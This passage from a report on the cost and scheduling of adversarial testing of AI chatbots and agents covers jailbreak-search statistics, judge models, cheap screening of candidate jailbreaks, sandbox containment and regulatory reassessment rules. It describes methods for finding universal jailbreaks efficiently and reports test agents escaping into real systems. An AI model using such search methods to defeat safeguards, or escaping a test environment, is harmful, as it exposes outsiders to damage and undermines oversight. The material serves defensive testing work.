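This result has limitations, even for software. Böhme and Falk estimated how thousands of machines would perform by rescaling the timings from ordinary runs. They assumed that extra machines would need no time to coordinate, which makes large searches look more efficient than they are. The pattern also varied across the six programs in one test. Three gave even worse returns than the doubling rule predicts, and in one of the six, code coverage rose unexpectedly late in the search.

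Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on language models and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the designed ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert clearly needed fewer attempts per success, but may not have uncovered new kinds of weakness. Both sets worked best against the same models in the same subject areas, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert had mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found.

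Successful attacks can also keep accumulating steadily with no sign of higher costs. In one of the two *AutoRISE* searches, successes accumulated at a nearly constant rate from the start. The other search explored for a long time before two further kinds of attack began to work. A constant rate of success is compatible with the result for software, because a search can repeat one technique indefinitely without finding another.

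The general pattern therefore probably applies to a single search method used against an unchanged model, but there is no good reason to expect the same doubling. A new model version, a new tool or a better attacking model can make some new findings cheap again. A developer can check its own case by plotting distinct techniques found against money spent. If the curve flattens, changing the method is likely to help more than running the same search longer.

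### Ways to spend less

Some ways of saving money weaken the test much more than others. The table shows four of them, each applied separately to the weekly budget of about $5,070.

| Change | Weekly saving | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Use batch prices | $450 | Immediate answers |
| Switch to the cheapest judge | $190 | Accuracy |
| Replay a random quarter of the library | $3,800 | Speed in finding returned failures |
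| Recheck flagged answers with a stronger judge | $1,660 | Any real failures the second judge dismisses |

The easiest way to save money is to submit requests in large batches, for which Anthropic charges half price if the customer doesn't need the answers at once. This suits replay, because the attacks are fixed in advance, but not adaptive attacks, where each attempt has to wait for the answer to the previous one. The discount doesn't apply to Anthropic's managed agent sessions, but agents can save money through caching, which lowers the price of text that the model has recently processed. In Anthropic's example, caching most of the input cuts the price of the coding session from $0.58 to about $0.43.

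A cheaper judge can cost more overall. With Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens, the weekly verdicts would cost $10 instead of $200. But each false alarm costs $8.33 in human time, so 23 extra false alarms among 50,000 answers would cancel the saving. The cheaper judge could also miss more real failures. Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini as their judge and compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the safe answers but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of requests in one subject area. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not be counted as universal.

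Spending slightly more on judging can save much more on review. Having Opus 5.5 recheck the 500 flagged answers would add about $4 a week, and if it correctly dismissed 200 of them, the team would save nearly 17 hours of human review. People should still check a random sample of the dismissed answers.

Sampling saves the most money of the four but delays some discoveries. If a bad update makes 20 stored attacks work again, and each succeeds every time, a random quarter of the library has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only one attack works again, the chance is 25% each week. Sampling is therefore riskier for rare, serious failures than for broad ones.

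A search for working attacks can save money by running small tests before large ones. Trying all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks on all 360 harmful requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on 40 requests, eight in each of five subject areas, which took 240,000 attempts. An attack advanced in a subject area only if it worked on at least four of the eight requests, and attacks that advanced were then tried on larger sets. They estimate that this screening cuts an attacker's typical cost from $925 to $164 on Grok 4.5, and from about $3,300 to $393 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screening each attack on 30 requests instead of eight would save less, raising the Gemini figure to $979.

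This kind of screening works well for finding universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works 75% of the time passes the first test about 97% of the time. But most developers would want to know about an attack that works 20% of the time, and such an attack fails the first test about 94% of the time. A developer could lower the threshold to one success in eight, but would then carry many more weak attacks into the next round.

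A spending limit on each run also controls costs. *Beyond Success Rate* stopped any agent that exceeded its budget, counted the run as a failure, and reports that most successful models finished well below the limit. But a limit will hide slow attacks, so the team should record how many runs the limit stopped. The team can also spread the cost of an expensive search by turning the results into a fixed test set, as Zhang and colleagues did.

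### The cost of containment

Testing an agent can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations after test agents reached real systems. Besides any damage to outsiders, such an incident keeps other tests from running and takes staff time to investigate.

Repeated testing increases the risk that an attempted attack reaches a real system. A weekly replay of 50,000 attempts adds up to 2.6 million a year. If one in a million reached a real system, the developer should expect two or three incidents a year.

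Computing is a small part of the cost of an isolated environment. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container, a separate space where a model can run code, with a five-minute minimum and 1,550 free hours a month. If each of the 50,000 tries in a run used a container for five minutes, the run would cost about $208 before subtracting the free hours.

Building a realistic environment costs much more. An agent that handles email, for example, needs a fake mail server, invented contacts and documents, and accounts with no access to anything real. If two engineers spent a month on this at $100 an hour, that would cost about $32,000. The environment also has to change whenever the product gains a tool, and one day of upkeep a week would add about $41,600 a year.

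A sealed environment also makes the test less realistic. The test can't show how the agent would respond to a live web page that someone recently changed, and an agent may behave differently if its surroundings look fake. Letting the agent reach a short list of outside sites would restore some realism, but each site gives the agent another possible way to escape the environment.

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* compares the cost of fuzzing with the cost of not fuzzing, which is mostly the cost of responding to vulnerabilities that fuzzing could have prevented. The cost of fuzzing includes a one-time set-up cost, a cost for each run, and a cost for handling each bug. For agents, a developer should also include the expected damage from a test escaping, which is the chance of an escape multiplied by the damage it would do. This expected damage could be large enough to justify running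 fewer tests in a better environment, even when computing is cheap.

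## How often to test

Each round of testing costs money and, for agents, adds to the risk of an escape, so a developer has to decide when another round is worth it. Recent rules for the largest AI companies specify when to reassess a model and when to report on it, but mostly let the company decide how often to attack it. A simple calculation gives a starting point, but the answer depends heavily on what each test can find.

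### What the rules require

Rules on AI safety often combine capability evaluations, adversarial tests and audits. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, often with its protections removed. An adversarial test, such as red-teaming, checks whether the protections withstand attacks. An audit checks whether the company did what it promised or what the law required. A new jailbreak can invalidate an adversarial test's result overnight, but it doesn't change what the unprotected model can do. A company could pass an audit by running every test it promised, even if the tests were weak.

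The most detailed rules on timing are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The safety and security chapter covers only models that could cause very large-scale harm. Companies must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, major cyberattacks and mass manipulation, so the chapter may not cover a jailbreak that produces one fraudulent email.

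A company that signs the code must complete a full risk assessment before it releases a model, including tests of the safeguards against jailbreaking and other attacks. It must reassess the model if it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The code gives examples such as further training, new tools, new uses, and developments that undermine earlier evaluations, which could include a new method of attack. If the company plans such a change, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the changed model. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

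For its most capable models, the company also has to send regulators an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, behavior and access to tools haven't changed. This exemption applies even if attackers have improved in the meantime, though a serious new attack could still require an update on other grounds.

The code requires companies to keep running lighter tests, which can be automated, between full assessments. Each company chooses what triggers these tests, such as elapsed time or wider access for users, and must justify the choice. The code sets no maximum interval. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most full evaluations, so companies could hardly run them weekly. The only passage that calls for "frequent red-teaming" is about the security of the company's networks and buildings.

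Illinois and New York have laws with similar duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train the largest models. Illinois's SB 315 also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an "independent audit of compliance". The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls. An auditor could probably do much of this by examining records and interviewing staff, without attacking the model. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly), proposed a published risk assessment at least every 90 days and a yearly audit.

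New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The amendment as introduced, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a public report with each new or substantially modified model. The developer explains how it decides which modifications are substantial. The amendment also calls for summaries of certain risk assessments every three months, unless the state agrees to another schedule. These assessments cover the developer's internal use of its models, so they aren't quarterly tests of the product customers use.

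| | On a release or change | On a calendar |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Full assessment before release and before a material change | Report on top models every six months, review of safety framework every year |
| Illinois | Public report on each new or substantially modified model | Review of safety framework and outside audit every year |
| New York | Public report on each new or substantially modified model | Review of safety framework every year, summaries of internal-use risks every three months |

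The rules also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Both states allow 72 hours for a critical safety incident, and the EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These periods start when the company learns of the problem, so they don't shorten the time before anyone notices it.

Companies sometimes promise more than this, but rarely in a form that outsiders could check. OpenAI, for example, committed to continuous automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 without specifying how much searching it would do. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* reports that ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, uses Promptfoo to screen its systems continuously for more than 50 types of vulnerability and tracks the attack success rate for each model update. The announcement calls one-time audits inadequate, but neither it nor a vendor's advice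 to test every week provides evidence that any particular interval works better than another.

### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Suppose that new failures appear at random times and a team tests every T days. On average, a failure appears halfway between two tests, so the next test comes T/2 days later. If each test has probability d of catching the failure, independently of the others, the team needs 1/d tests on average. The failure therefore survives an average of 1/d − 1 tests, and each of those adds another T days. The mean delay before discovery is

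T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

A weekly test that catches a failure 20% of the time has a mean delay of 7 × (5 − 0.5) = 31.5 days. A test every 90 days that catches it 80% of the time has a mean delay of 90 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 67.5 days. The weaker test finds failures sooner because the team runs it about 13 times as often. The table gives the mean delay in days for other combinations.

| Time between tests | Catches 20% | Catches 50% | Catches 80% |
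|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 days | 31.5 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| 30 days | 135 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 90 days | 405 | 135 | 67.5 |

This comparison is unfair to the quarterly test if the team could spend as much on it as on 13 weekly ones. Suppose the team saves up 13 weekly tests and runs them all at once every 91 days. If each has a 20% chance of catching a failure, the chance that at least one does is

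1 − 0.8¹³ = 94.5%

and the mean delay is about 51 days, compared with 31.5 for weekly testing. Spreading the tests out is clearly better in this case. But if each test has only a 1% chance of catching the failure, the mean delay is about 697 days either way. For failures that are hard to find, the total amount of testing matters far more than its timing. Frequent testing mainly helps with failures that a single run would probably catch.

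### The cheapest interval

More frequent testing costs more but leaves each failure exposed for less time. Let c be the cost of a test, r the number of new failures per day, and h the harm that each undiscovered failure does per day. The total cost per day is

c/T + r × h × T(1/d − 1/2)

The first part is the cost of testing and the second is the cost of harm. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

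T = √(c / (r × h × (1/d − 1/2)))

Suppose a test costs $5,000, about as much as the weekly replay in the worked budget. If a new failure appears every 60 days, does $1,000 of harm a day, and has a 50% chance of being caught by each test, the cheapest interval is

√(5,000 / (1/60 × 1,000 × 1.5)) = √200 ≈ 14 days

| Time between tests | Testing, per day | Harm, per day | Total, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
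| 1 day | $5,000 | $25 | $5,025 |
| 7 days | $714 | $175 | $889 |
| 14 days | $357 | $350 | $707 |
| 30 days | $167 | $750 | $917 |
| 90 days | $56 | $2,250 | $2,306 |

A team doesn't need precise figures to use this formula. Testing twice or half as often as the ideal raises the total cost by only 25%. Because of the square root, a harm estimate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two. Larger differences in harm still matter: the cheapest interval would be about a day and a half if each failure did $100,000 of harm a day, and more than four months if it did $10 a day.

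The formula can also help a team decide whether to buy a better test. If each test is run at its best interval, the one with the lower c × (1/d − 1/2) costs less overall. Raising d from 50% to 80% halves the part in parentheses, so the better test is worth up to twice as much per run. Even a perfect test would be worth only three times as much per run as one that catches half of all failures.

Harm is the hardest figure to estimate. A team can count its past failures to estimate r and look up what it spends on each run, but much of the harm happens outside the company, to people who may never report it. A company that counts only its own losses will test less often than the public would want.

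### Where the calculation goes wrong

The formula assumes that every test is a fresh chance to catch a failure, which is mostly false for replay. Repeating a test may catch a failure it missed because the model happened to refuse that day, but replaying the library will never catch a failure that none of its attacks expose.

The weekly test's 20% catch rate could mean two things. If each failure has a 20% chance of being caught each week, the mean delay is 31.5 days, as calculated. If the library instead covers a fifth of all failures and catches those every time, the team would find that fifth in an average of 3.5 days and never find the rest. Replay works more like the second case, because a stored jailbreak that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

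Suppose the library covers 40% of new failures and the team finds the others only through a deep search every 90 days, which catches each of them 80% of the time. With a weekly replay, the mean delay across all failures is

0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 67.5 = 41.9 days

Running the replay daily instead of weekly reduces this by about one day, to 40.7 days. Keeping the weekly replay but running the search every 45 days reduces it to 21.7 days. Searches can also miss the same failure repeatedly if the team never changes its method.

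Many failures appear when the developer changes the system, which happens at known times rather than at random. Testing each change before it goes live reduces the delay to zero for any failure the test catches, which testing on a fixed schedule can't do. The formula is more useful for failures whose timing the developer can't predict, such as those caused by an unannounced change at the company that hosts the model.

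The spacing of the tests matters too. If a team runs two evenly spaced tests every two weeks, the average time between a failure appearing and the next test is 3.5 days. If the two tests are a day apart and the next pair comes 13 days later, the average rises to about six days, because most failures appear in the long gap. Teams that test whenever they have time, or only when the product changes, could easily end up with such gaps.

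Harm also varies over time. A weakness that nobody outside the developer has noticed may do no harm for months, then a great deal in the week after somebody publishes it, so the developer should hurry when a technique becomes public. The formula also justifies testing 10 times as often for a kind of failure that does 100 times as much harm. For some failures, such as help with a biological weapon, one answer could be a disaster. Averaging harm over days makes little sense for these, and the developer should spend more on preventing them before release.

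Finally, discovery doesn't end the exposure. If repairs take R days, the mean exposure time is

T(1/d − 1/2) + R

Suppose each test catches half of all failures and repairs take 30 days. Weekly testing gives a mean exposure of 40.5 days. Daily testing costs seven times as much and reduces exposure only to 31.5 days. Keeping the weekly tests and halving the repair time reduces it to 25.5 days. More frequent testing cannot reduce exposure below the repair time, whether that is the minimum of three days in the HaloGuard cycle or the half-year wait in the backlog example.

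### Comparing the schedules

To compare the four basic schedules with a mixed one, suppose a product develops six failures a year. Three are old failures that return when the developer changes something. One comes from an unannounced change by the host, one from a newly published technique, and one from an unpublished technique.

The developer makes a change every 30 days and releases a new version every 180 days. Every schedule includes a full replay and a deep search before each release. A full replay costs $5,070, including human review, and catches every failure that the library covers. All the teams promptly add published techniques to their libraries. A deep search costs $50,000 and has an 80% chance of finding the unpublished technique.

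The always-on team also replays the whole library daily and runs an automated search that has a 1% chance each day of finding the unpublished technique. The mixed team replays a small core of 1,000 attacks after each change, replays a quarter of the library every week, and runs a deep search every 90 days. It also tests each newly published technique within a day.

The middle columns give the mean delay, in days, before each kind of failure is discovered. The next column gives the sum of these delays, each multiplied by the number of failures of that kind in a year.

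| Schedule | Developer's change | Host's change | Published technique | Unpublished technique | Total failure-days a year | Cost of testing a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release-only | 90 | 90 | 90 | 135 | 585 | $110,000 |
| Every 30 days | 15 | 15 | 15 | 135 | 210 | $161,000 |
| After each change | 0 | 15 | 15 | 135 | 165 | $161,000 |
| Always-on | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 61 | 64 | $1,951,000 |
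| Mixed | 0 | 14 | 1 | 67.5 | 83 | $281,000 |

The best schedule depends on how much harm an undiscovered failure does:

- below about $120 a day, release-only testing has the lowest total cost
- from there to about $1,460 a day, testing after each change is cheapest
- from $1,460 to about $88,000 a day, the mixed schedule is cheapest
- above that, always-on testing is worth its price

Monthly testing is never the best choice here, because it costs the same as testing after each change and is slower to find failures that the developer causes. It would be more useful for a product that rarely changes, since a team that tests only after changes could go a long time without testing. If the product never changed, the three returned failures in the example wouldn't happen, which would greatly strengthen the case for testing only at release.

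These thresholds depend on invented figures. If a deep search cost $10,000 instead of $50,000, the mixed schedule would become the cheapest at about $490 a day. Most of the always-on team's bill pays for people to check flagged answers, so if the judge were accurate enough that replay needed no human review, always-on testing would become the cheapest at about $11,000 a day. But the table leaves out the cost of the always-on team's automated search, and including it would raise that threshold.

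Repair time adds the same amount to every row. If each repair takes 30 days, it adds 180 failure-days a year, more than the total for testing after each change. Cutting repairs to 15 days would save 90 failure-days, slightly more than switching from testing after each change to the mixed schedule. A developer with slow repairs should probably speed them up before buying more testing.

### Building a mixed schedule

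The mixed schedule is a reasonable starting point for a chatbot or agent that changes often and could do moderate harm. Each part of the schedule addresses a different source of failures.

The replay after each change should finish before the change goes live. It should cover the permanent core of the library, plus harmless requests that sound dangerous, to check for over-refusal. At the prices in the worked budget, running 1,000 attacks five times each costs about $90 in compute, so cost is no reason to skip the replay after a small edit to the system prompt. Developers should run the whole library against each new model version, and should also search for new attacks after a new pretraining run or when the model gets a new tool.

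This also applies to changes that come from outside. Natanzi and Tang list safety regression tests among the defenses against people who could weaken a model's safeguards by supplying training data or model updates. They also count having no way to return to an earlier version as a weakness in a deployed system. If a test after launch shows that old attacks are working again, a team that can undo the change doesn't need to wait for a repair.

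The weekly sample is meant to catch changes that the developer didn't make or didn't think were important. The team should rotate through the library in a fixed order instead of drawing attacks at random. If a single stored attack starts to work again and always succeeds, testing a quarter of the library each week in a fixed rotation will find it after an average of 14 days. Testing a random quarter each week would take an average of 7 × (4 − 0.5) = 24.5 days, because chance could leave the attack out for months. The daily checks for changes in the model's word probabilities can shorten the wait further, since the team can run the full library as soon as a check detects a change.

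The deep search is the most expensive part, so its interval deserves its own calculation. In the example, it looks for one unpublished technique a year, costs $50,000, and succeeds 80% of the time. If an undiscovered failure does $1,000 of harm a day, the cheapest interval is

√(50,000 / (1/365 × 1,000 × 0.75)) ≈ 156 days

or about five months. A search every 90 days is cheapest when the harm is about $3,000 a day. The team should run the next search early if it has made a major change, or if outsiders are reporting techniques that it had never seen. It can wait longer if several different methods have found nothing new.

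The team should test a newly published attack technique immediately, because many people can try it as soon as they read about it. Trying it five times on each of 40 harmful requests takes 200 attempts and costs about $3.60 in computing. Most of the cost is labor, because a person has to adapt the technique to the product. If the published version fails, the team should try a few adaptive versions before deciding that the product is safe.

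Researchers claimed about three new attacks a day in early 2026, by Iyer and colleagues' count, which is too many for a person to examine each one closely. An automated system could first try each attack as published. People could then adapt the ones that work on similar products or could cause serious harm.

A team can measure how well its schedule works by planting failures in a private copy of the product. It might remove an old repair, weaken a guard, or restore a system prompt with a known problem, without telling the testers. The share of planted failures that each run catches estimates d, and repeated runs show whether a failure missed once is usually missed again. Planted failures tend to be ones the team already understands, so the estimate will probably be too high for unknown techniques. The team can check this by counting how many of the attacks reported by outsiders its own tests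 would have found.
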